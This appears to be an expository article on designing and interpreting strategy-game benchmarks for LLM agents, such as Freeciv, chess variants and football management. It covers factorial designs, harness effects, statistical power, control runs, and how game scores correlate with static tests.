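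*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a scheme that needs fewer set-ups for a grid-based game. It first tests agents with every disturbance, including noisy sensors and a changing environment, then with one disturbance at a time. With three two-way choices, such as harness, opponents and length, changing one at a time takes four set-ups per model, while a full factorial, which tests every combination, takes eight. But changing one at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of choices. For example, a scaffold that helps only in long games would seem useless if tested only in short ones.

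Laboratories can also bring their own harnesses, as in version 0.2 of StarSkirmish. This measures the best agent each laboratory can build, so the result also reflects its engineers' skill and the time they spent. The choice of harness can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, on which the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other under a shared scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool. For Freeciv, organizers could give every laboratory the same number of practice games, on maps that don't appear in the test. That would make the contest fairer, but it would still rank agents rather than the models inside them.

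### Two agents, one saved position

CivHarness, the Freeciv software from Liu and colleagues, allows a closer comparison, because two agents can take over the same game in the middle. To compare agents A and B from turn 40 of a 120-turn game, an experimenter would:

1. Save the game at turn 40.
2. Restore the save eight times, each time with a different branch seed, and let agent A play each branch to turn 120.
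3. Restore it eight more times with the same eight seeds and let agent B play.
4. Subtract B's average final score from A's.
5. Repeat this for many saved positions and average the differences.

The software has to pass a replay check before anyone can trust the result. Replaying the same save, branch seed and recorded actions must produce the same state, which CivHarness confirms by comparing digests (short codes computed from the full state). The model doesn't have to give the same replies twice, because the replay uses its recorded actions. CivHarness also checks that each branch restores the opponents' settings. If a restored game switched the rivals from "normal" to "easy", the agent in that branch would look better than it was.

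With 45 positions and eight branches each, every agent plays 360 partial games. Starting at turn 40 cuts the total from 43,200 turns to 28,800, but model calls fall by a smaller proportion because later turns involve more units and cities. To reduce model calls further, each agent could play only ten turns and leave the rest to the built-in AI, which needs none. Liu and colleagues used about 7,000 replays by the built-in AI for their main measurement of scoreboard traps in Freeciv. However, the built-in AI may fail to follow through on an agent's good plan.

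Branching from a saved position doesn't measure how well a model reaches a good position. Untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 7.4 points when it played all 120 turns of Liu and colleagues' test games, and 40.7 when it took over saved positions from those games at turn 40. Playing its own opening lowered its score by more than 30 points. The strongest trained version scored 23.4 from the start and about 56 from turn 40. Training therefore added about 16 points in both cases, which tripled the score over the full game but raised it by only 39% from turn 40.

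A save also lacks the agent's notes, so the experimenter has to decide what an agent starting at turn 40 should know. The position doesn't isolate a single skill either. *RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) includes five short scenarios for a real-time strategy game, each built around one demand, such as defending several fronts. Human raters scored each scenario highest on its intended demand, but found that it called for other skills too. A saved Freeciv position with an enemy army outside a city would probably also require several skills.

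### A full design for two models

To measure the whole game, an experimenter could combine four factors:

| Factor | Coded −½ | Coded +½ |
|---|---|---|
| Model (M) | B | A |
| Harness (H) | BaseLang | SAGA |
| Opponents (O) | Normal | Hard |
| Turn limit (L) | 60 | 120 |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or cells. Playing each cell once from each of 49 starting positions takes 784 games, or 392 per model. With unpaired games, 392 per model is the number needed to detect a win rate of 60% against one of 50%. Every cell uses the same 49 map and game seeds and the same seat. The experimenter should tell the agents the turn limit and clear SAGA's memory before every game. The experimenter should also run a trial among built-in players to confirm that "hard" is harder than "normal".

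Raw scores grow during a game, so scores from the 60-turn and 120-turn games would be hard to compare. One solution is to have the built-in AI play the agent's seat from the same start, for the same number of turns, against normal opponents. The agent's score is then its raw score as a percentage of the built-in AI's average, so 100 means the agent matched that average, and an eliminated agent gets zero.

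The experimenter then fits this regression:

score = μ + β_M M + β_H H + β_O O + β_L L + β_MH MH + β_MO MO + β_ML ML + β_HO HO + β_HL HL + β_OL OL + u_s + v_s M + ε

Here μ is the overall average. The random effect u_s is how much starting position s helps both models, v_s is how much it favours A over B, and ε is the remaining luck. Each β measures one effect:

| Coefficient | What it measures |
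|---|---|
| β_M | A's average lead over B |
| β_H | Average gain from using SAGA instead of BaseLang |
| β_O, β_L | Average effect of harder opponents, and of a longer game |
| β_MH | How much A's lead changes when the harness changes |
| β_MO | How much A's lead changes against harder opponents |
| β_ML | How much A's lead changes in a longer game |
| β_HO, β_HL | How much SAGA's advantage changes with the opponents, and with the length |
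| β_OL | How much the effect of harder opponents changes with the length |

The ratings of Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in CivBench V show how to read β_M and β_MH together. If Kimi is model A and the Briefed set-up is coded +½, then β_M is 22 and β_MH is 166. Kimi leads by 105 points under Briefed (22 + 83) and trails by 61 under Simple (22 − 83). The order reverses between set-ups whenever |β_MH|/2 is larger than |β_M|.

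How precise would this be? In the ten-game test by Jin and colleagues, the standard deviation was about 23% of the average score for SAGA and 36% for Mastaba. Suppose that luck within a cell has a standard deviation of 28 points on the percentage scale. Leaving v_s aside for now,

SE(β_M) = 2 × 28/√784 = 2 points

SE(β_MH) = 4 × 28/√784 = 4 points

The experiment would have 80% power to detect an average lead of 5.6 points, or a change of 11.2 points in that lead between harnesses. Measuring the change as precisely as the lead would take four times as many games. The regression could also include three-way terms to test, for example, whether a harness favours one model only in long games, but their standard errors would be 8 points, twice the standard error for the change between harnesses.

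The v_s term is a reason to use many starting positions. If A's lead varies between starts with a standard deviation of 14 points, the standard error of β_M rises from 2 to 2.8 points with 49 starts. Playing each cell seven times from each of seven starts would take the same number of games, but the standard error would be 5.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend reporting the size of the interaction between model and harness as

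partial η² = SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error)

where SS is the sum of squares, the part of the total variation that belongs to each source. This measure tends to come out too high in small experiments. A large value doesn't prove that the models changed places, and a small one doesn't rule it out, so they ask for a count of reversals as well. With only two harnesses, neither figure says much about a third.

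### What to drop on a small budget

A 300-turn game of CivBench VI would cost about $0.10 to $0.76 per turn. At those prices, and with the same assumptions about luck, the full design and three smaller ones compare as follows:

| Design, with 49 starts | Games | Rough cost | Detectable lead | Detectable change between harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 784 | $7,000–$54,000 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| 120-turn games only | 392 | $5,000–$36,000 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
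| 120 turns, normal opponents only | 196 | $2,400–$18,000 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| 120 turns, normal opponents, one harness | 98 | $1,200–$9,000 | 15.8 | None |

The 60-turn games are the best games to cut first, because the experimenter can still record scores at turn 60 of the longer games. Those scores wouldn't measure how well each model plans for an early deadline, since an agent that expects 120 turns has good reason to still be investing at turn 60.

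Dropping the hard opponents means the experiment can't show whether A's lead would hold against stronger play. The remaining 196 games test two models with two harnesses each, which Zhang and colleagues consider the smallest valid design for dividing the variation between model and harness. Without the second harness, the experiment can show that A beats B with SAGA, but not that A is better with other harnesses.

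With about 20 games, it is better not to rank the models. Andrews and colleagues treat their 23 games of Civilization VI as a pilot study and focus on what the agents did during play, such as how often they checked on their rivals.

### Control runs

An agent that gives random legal orders through the same interface shows how many points the interface and rules produce without any skill. Liu and colleagues' comparison of scaffolds has no such agent, so it can't show how much of direct prompting's 7.6 points reflects skill. A second control is a short script that founds cities wherever it can and always researches the cheapest technology. If a language model can't beat the script, its score is weak evidence of planning. The built-in AI can't replace these controls because it doesn't play through the agent's interface, as Andrews and colleagues note about their own benchmark.

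Games with identical built-in players in all four seats test whether the seats are fair, and they need no model calls. If the seats are fair, each should finish first in about 25% of games. Over 400 games, a rate outside roughly 21% to 29% would suggest an unfair seat.

The experimenter can test the analysis by running model A twice and labelling half of its games "B". A's estimated lead over "B" should be close to zero. If it is far from zero, something other than the model differs between the two halves, such as server speed or uncleared memory.

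The experiment needs a rule, set in advance, for handling games that fail for technical reasons, as some did in Liu and colleagues' scaffold comparison. If one model's games fail more often when they run long, dropping the failed games changes its average. Andrews and colleagues count a game only if it used the fixed versions of the scenario, playbook and harness, reached a natural end or the turn limit, and left complete logs. The number of excluded games in each cell should appear beside the scores.

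### Changing the rules

A model may do well in Freeciv because it has read a lot about the game. Changing the rules tests whether it can adapt. *From Winning to Understanding*, the Red Alert benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also varies the rules. Models play 30-minute matches against each other and against rule-based opponents with different styles. They also receive instructions, such as to surround the enemy, to test whether a person can steer them. None of the six models was best at everything.

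Chess gives a cleaner measurement, because a model can face the same position under two sets of rules. In atomic chess, a capture also blows up the pieces around it. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions under both standard and atomic rules. Under atomic rules, the models' moves gave away 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning as under standard rules. The benchmark selects positions where ordinary chess habits mislead, so the effect would probably be smaller in an average position.

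A model may score lower under new rules because the new game is harder, not because it failed to adapt. The best strategy can also change with the rules. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan ran tournaments between chess programs that gave different weights to 11 strategic features. Across seven chess variants, six of the features helped in some variants and hurt in others.

In Freeciv, the experimenter could edit the ruleset, for example by making Settlers cost three citizens, and add the rule change to the regression as a fifth factor, R. The coefficient β_MR would show whether the change hurts one model more than the other. Any general increase in difficulty would affect both models and mostly cancel out. The prompt should state the new rules, because otherwise the test also measures how quickly a model discovers them. An invented ruleset is better than the classic one, which may be in the models'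 training data.

Changing the ruleset may affect models differently. Liu and colleagues trained a judge under the civ2civ3 ruleset. Its accuracy on scoreboard traps fell from 78% under those rules to 59% under the classic rules, while GPT-6 Astra's rose from 34% to 49%. The two sets of positions came from different games, so the rules may not be the only cause.

### What to publish

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card" covering seven layers of the harness. For a Freeciv agent, it might look like this:

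| Layer | What the card covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, and its limits | Two minutes per reply, no internet access |
| Tool | Available actions and error messages | Menu of legal orders; a rejected order returns a reason |
| Context | Context size, summaries, retrieval and memory | 32,000 tokens; older turns summarized; memory cleared after each game |
| Scheduling | Order of calls, retries and stopping rule | One call per unit; up to five attempts per order |
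| Observability | What the logs contain | Every prompt, reply and order |
| Verification | Checks on the model's output | Legality check, no self-review |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | No access to saved games; no human help |

The card shows how harnesses differ but doesn't measure how much each difference matters. It also has no fields for the game itself, so a Freeciv report should add the game version and ruleset, map size, seeds, seats, opponents' level, turn limit, victory conditions and treatment of eliminated players. If the researchers also publish the saves, branch seeds and recorded orders, anyone with CivHarness can replay the games without paying for model calls.

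## Do results in games agree with results on static tests?

Results in games and on static tests agree loosely. Models that do well on math and coding tests tend to do better in several games, but some of the best-known correlations were calculated from only seven or eight models, too few to tell a strong relation from a weak one. Nobody seems to have published such a correlation for Freeciv or Civilization, so the evidence comes from other games.

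### Correlations from a handful of models

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests 13 models on six video games. It also compares how eight of those models rank in five of the games with how they rank on 20 other benchmarks. It measures agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, correlated strongly with math and coding tests. Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama told mostly in text, correlated with a language test.

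Five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations, and about five would be significant at the usual 5% level even if the games and benchmarks were unrelated. The choice of models matters more. Five of the eight were reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before answering. All five scored above zero in Sokoban, while the other three scored zero. A benchmark that ranked the reasoning models above the others, but ordered the models at random within each group, would still have an average correlation of about 0.74 with Sokoban. So the result may show only that long reasoning helps with both Sokoban and math.

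The same paper predicts game rankings from scores in five subject areas, with a correlation of 0.93 for Sokoban and 0.25 for the number puzzle 2048. The 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. Fitting five weights and a constant to eight models would explain 5/7 of the variance in random numbers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. (The weights seem to exclude negative values, which would lower that figure somewhat.)

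*LLM CHESS* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.686 between models' chess ratings and their scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The p-value of 0.089 implies that only seven models had both scores. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with anything from no correlation to a nearly perfect one.

*Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), however, found that scores on a benchmark based on the television series *Squid Game* had a correlation of 0.37 with Chatbot Arena and low correlations with two other benchmarks. It suggests that static and dynamic abilities may be largely separate. Chatbot Arena is an odd choice for that argument, because it ranks models by people's votes on their replies and has no answer key. The correlation of 0.37 also lies well inside the interval from the chess study, so the two findings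 don't contradict each other.

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia et al., 2025) compared eight open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of harder reasoning tasks, and dialogue games such as Taboo and Wordle. Larger models generally did better on both the static tests and the games. But Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which were close on the static tests, scored very differently in several games. Momentè and colleagues take this as a sign that games distinguish better between models. They could be right, but a noisy test also spreads similar models apart, so a wide gap is useful only if it appears again when the models replay the game.

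### How a shared skill can produce a low correlation

Suppose that one underlying ability drives both kinds of score, with a correlation of 0.8 across all models, from small open ones to the frontier. An evaluator who tests only frontier models will find a lower figure, because these models differ less from each other. If their static scores vary half as much as those of all models, the correlation among them is

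0.8 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.8² + 0.8² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.55

Luck lowers it further. If R is the reliability of a score, meaning the share of its variance that reflects lasting differences between the models compared, then

r_observed = r_true × √(R_static × R_game)

This effect is called attenuation. If the true correlation between the two skills is 0.55, and the reliability is 0.9 for the static test and 0.5 for the game, the evaluator should expect an observed correlation of 0.55 × √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.37. That happens to equal the *Squid Game* result, although the two skills in this example have a lot in common.

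A small sample makes an estimated correlation very uncertain, though it doesn't lower the estimate much on average. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.37 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.85.

Civilization would be an extreme case, because final science output in CivBench VI had a reliability of only about 0.039 for a single game. Even if science output depended on exactly the same ability as a perfectly reliable static test, the correlation between them over single games would be only √0.039 ≈ 0.20. Averaging ten games per model would raise it to about 0.54. An evaluator who has repeated games can estimate the reliability and correct the correlation for it, but with eight models the corrected figure is just as uncertain as the original.

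A study can also easily overstate the agreement between tests by including models of very different ability. If it includes both a weak 7-billion-parameter model and a frontier model, almost any two tests will agree, because the frontier model scores higher on almost all of them.

### Twenty years at a football club

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models each run a simulated football club for 20 game years. The model buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and answers to a board that can fire it. The game pauses for decisions 340 to 400 times, and each time the model starts afresh with only a summary of the club's situation, searchable records and its own notebook. Every model played the same three seeds against scripted rivals.

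The paper concludes that scale, price, vendor and the number of tokens used do not predict how the models rank. The rank correlation between tokens and score was −0.19. With 15 models, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.64 to 0.36, so a moderate relation in either direction is still possible.

The claim about scale also needs qualifying. It rests partly on GPT-5.6 Terra beating GPT-5.6 Sol, but the scores were 86.66 and 86.40, which is a tie given how much scores varied between seeds. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, came last by more than 30 points. *FromPitch2Board* (2026), another football-management benchmark, has a clearer result on price. A DeepSeek model scored higher as a manager than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which cost 22 and 18 times as much.

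None of this shows that results in games disagree with results on static tests. FM-Bench does not compare its results with static scores, and price is a poor substitute for those scores because a cheap model can do very well on GSM8K.

FM-Bench does allow a more basic check, which is whether models rank similarly when the same game is set up differently. Wang, Gao and colleagues also put all 15 models into one shared league, where they competed for the same players. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is 0.58. Claude Fable 5 came first in both, but in the shared league Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth and MiniMax M3 rose from fourteenth to seventh.

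Some of the difference comes from the change of opponents, and some from luck, because the shared league ran only once. But if two sets of results for the same models in the same game correlate at only 0.58, a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 between a strategy game and a math test would be fairly high.

Rankings can be surprising even when the sample is large. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of models played 40 games of chess. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1325, Gemini 3 Flash 1297 and Claude Opus 4.5 only 236. With a gap of over 1,000 points, Opus, Anthropic's flagship at the time, would score less than 1% against Flash, Google's smaller model. Luck can't explain that gap, and the two models seem unlikely to differ so much in general ability.

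The interface may be part of the reason. Models received the position in chess notation without a list of legal moves, and lost the game after four illegal attempts at a move. The rating therefore partly measures how well a model can track the board from notation, which may depend on how much chess was in its training data.

### Knowing a strategy and carrying it out

A static test can measure whether a model knows what a good player would do, but a game also requires the model to do it at the right moment and without a reminder. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which models could explain a sound strategy and then fail to follow it.

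BALROG combines six game environments, from simple grid tasks that take dozens of steps to NetHack, a dungeon game that can take thousands. According to the *BALROG* page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, each model plays every task 5 to 25 times with different seeds and gets a progress score from 0 to 100. In three of the environments a single attempt can score only 0 or 100, while NetHack gives partial credit for depth and experience. BALROG's overall average therefore mixes quite different measurements, so any correlation between it and MMLU scores would be hard to interpret.

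FM-Bench has an example of the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. Claude Opus 4.8 understood that the scoring discounts idle cash. It wrote in its notebook in year 10 that it should spend the money on better players, and in year 19 that it should turn its reserves into young players, but it finished with about 2,100 million credits unspent.

In CivBench VI, Andrews and colleagues measured how often agents followed through on commitments such as "Build campuses in new cities". Within ten turns, the agents had carried out between 48.2% and 65.8% of them, depending on the model family, with partial execution counted as half. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the commitments. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with Haiku on 92%, so the labels seem reliable.

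The comparison between models is much weaker. The error bars overlap, and they are probably too narrow because they treat the 142 commitments as independent, although these came from only 27 diary entries.

Sensible changes of plan also count as failures. An agent that plans to found a city but builds archers when it sees an army approaching loses credit for good play. An agent could also score 100% by committing only to trivial things. A better test would branch the game at the point where the agent drops a plan, as CivHarness can in Freeciv, and compare the results of keeping the plan with those of dropping it.

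Another way to study the gap is to give the model the relevant knowledge and see how much of the gap remains. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes such an experiment with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives, and an expert had reached 20. Three models each achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when given a guide with all the strategic and tactical advice an experienced player could think of.

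Without good tactics, players ran out of time to carry out their plans. The main danger in the game is fatigue, which uses up the player's cards and ends the day early. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, and random play takes 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both took 2.1, so they got about half as many rounds per day as the expert.

Epoch AI later wrote a guide with step-by-step instructions, and it had a larger effect. So at least part of what looked like a failure to act may have been a failure to turn general advice into specific moves. It is hard to distinguish these two failures using only the score.

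### What a model already knows about the game

Leaked questions can raise a model's score on MMLU directly, because only the answer counts. Knowledge of a game usually helps less. Civilization has many published strategy guides, and Freeciv's source code is public, so a model may have read both expert advice and the rules that the game's built-in opponents follow. But the model still has to apply them to a map it has never seen, so Andrews and colleagues think memorised strategy matters less in their benchmark than decisions made during play.

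Games with a fixed script are more vulnerable to memorization. In Ace Attorney, the story and the correct evidence are the same every time, and fans have posted full transcripts. *lmgame-Bench* found that models whose output more closely resembled the transcripts also scored higher. After the researchers hid the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason, this correlation disappeared and the ranking changed. They also tested whether models could put shuffled frames from the first level of Super Mario Bros in order, and found no significant link between performance on this task and game scores. The software company Quesma (2026) found no sign that models already knew the solutions to the puzzle game Baba Is You, despite its popularity.

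A benchmark can also avoid the problem by design. FM-Bench uses no real players or clubs, so knowing who was good in 2024 doesn't help. Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers because it is obscure. Epoch AI also plots each model's score on the game against its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A model above the trend line is better at this game than its index would predict.

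An unfamiliar game can still have a shortcut. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts at Earthborne Rangers by exploiting one overpowered card. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the best human player had used the same card. Earlier models had used it too, but not to its full potential. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted the benchmark to measure learning in general, not whether a model finds "one weird trick". Finding the trick takes some skill, but that one discovery had raised the score as much as a broad improvement in play would.

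Frontier models have since improved at learning this game. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, whereas the models in the July report hardly improved with practice.

### Training on the game itself

A developer can also train a model directly on a game. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Freeciv with reinforcement learning, which makes the choices that led to better results more likely. Training started with the last 20 turns of the game, then moved to the last 40, the last 80 and finally whole games of 120 turns. The schedule totals 3,072 full or partial games per training run.

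Training raised the final score from 7.4 to about 23. Rewarding only that score was enough to reach 23.2, so the gain didn't depend on an elaborate method. The trained model also lost its whole civilization in about 4% of games, down from 30%.

The model had never played the test's starting positions, so it hadn't just memorised maps. But the rules, interface and opponents were the same as in training, so we can't tell from the gain whether the model became better at planning or only at playing Freeciv.

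*lmgame-Bench* did test for wider gains, with a similar-sized model, Qwen2.5-7B, and much simpler games. The researchers trained one copy on small Sokoban puzzles and another on a reduced version of Tetris:

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks), 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
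| Blocksworld, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| WebShop (simulated online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban nearly doubled the Tetris score and more than tripled the score on the 2D version of Blocksworld. But the score on the text version of Blocksworld barely changed, which suggests that the model may have learned to read grids more than to plan. Better grid reading doesn't easily explain the improvement at online shopping, which might reflect practice at acting over several turns, since the tests used the same prompt format as the training.

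GSM8K didn't improve, and database queries got worse. So a trained model can improve on a game leaderboard while its static scores stay flat, and a few such models in a sample would weaken the correlation between the two. Training on the game is therefore a confounder. A Freeciv table comparing the trained Qwen3-8B with a model that had no such training would partly reflect that difference in training.

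### Planning, or skill at one game?

The best argument for games is that they reveal behaviour that a list of separate questions cannot. In FM-Bench, which lasts 20 seasons, a new facility takes years to pay off, so a good manager stops building near the end. Claude Fable 5 cut such investments from 2.4 per season to 0.8 in the last four years. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised them from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19. Models that cut back late tended to have higher final scores (rank correlation 0.58 across the 15 models). Most of these models could probably answer a multiple-choice question about when to stop investing, but the game tests whether they actually stop.

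Those who see a game score as skill at one game through one interface can point to the people who played FM-Bench. Six tried it for the first time, and four were fired for good before the end. The best scored 74.64, below 12 of the 15 models' averages. It would be strange to conclude that these people plan worse than Claude Sonnet 5 in general. They had one attempt at an unfamiliar game, and a model's low score could equally come from the particular rules. (Six people are a small sample, and some spent only a couple of hours on it.)

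Momentè and colleagues also gave their eight models separate tests of mental skills. Planning was more closely related to the static tests than to the games, while working memory was significantly related only to the games. These results complicate the idea that games measure planning and static tests measure knowledge. Their dialogue games are short, though, and a game of Freeciv requires much more planning.

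Correlating games with static tests can't settle this argument. A high correlation would suggest that games are an expensive way to measure what MMLU or GSM8K already measures, and a low one could mean either that games capture something new or that they capture something irrelevant. The useful comparison involves a third task that people care about, such as running a long software project. An experimenter could test the same models on all three and fit

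project result = a + b × static score + c × game score

If c is clearly above zero, game results predict something about the project that the static test misses. A test with about 30 models would have an 80% chance of detecting this if results on the game and the project had a correlation of 0.5 after controlling for the static score. At CivBench VI's prices, ten games for each of 30 models would cost between $9,000 and $69,000.
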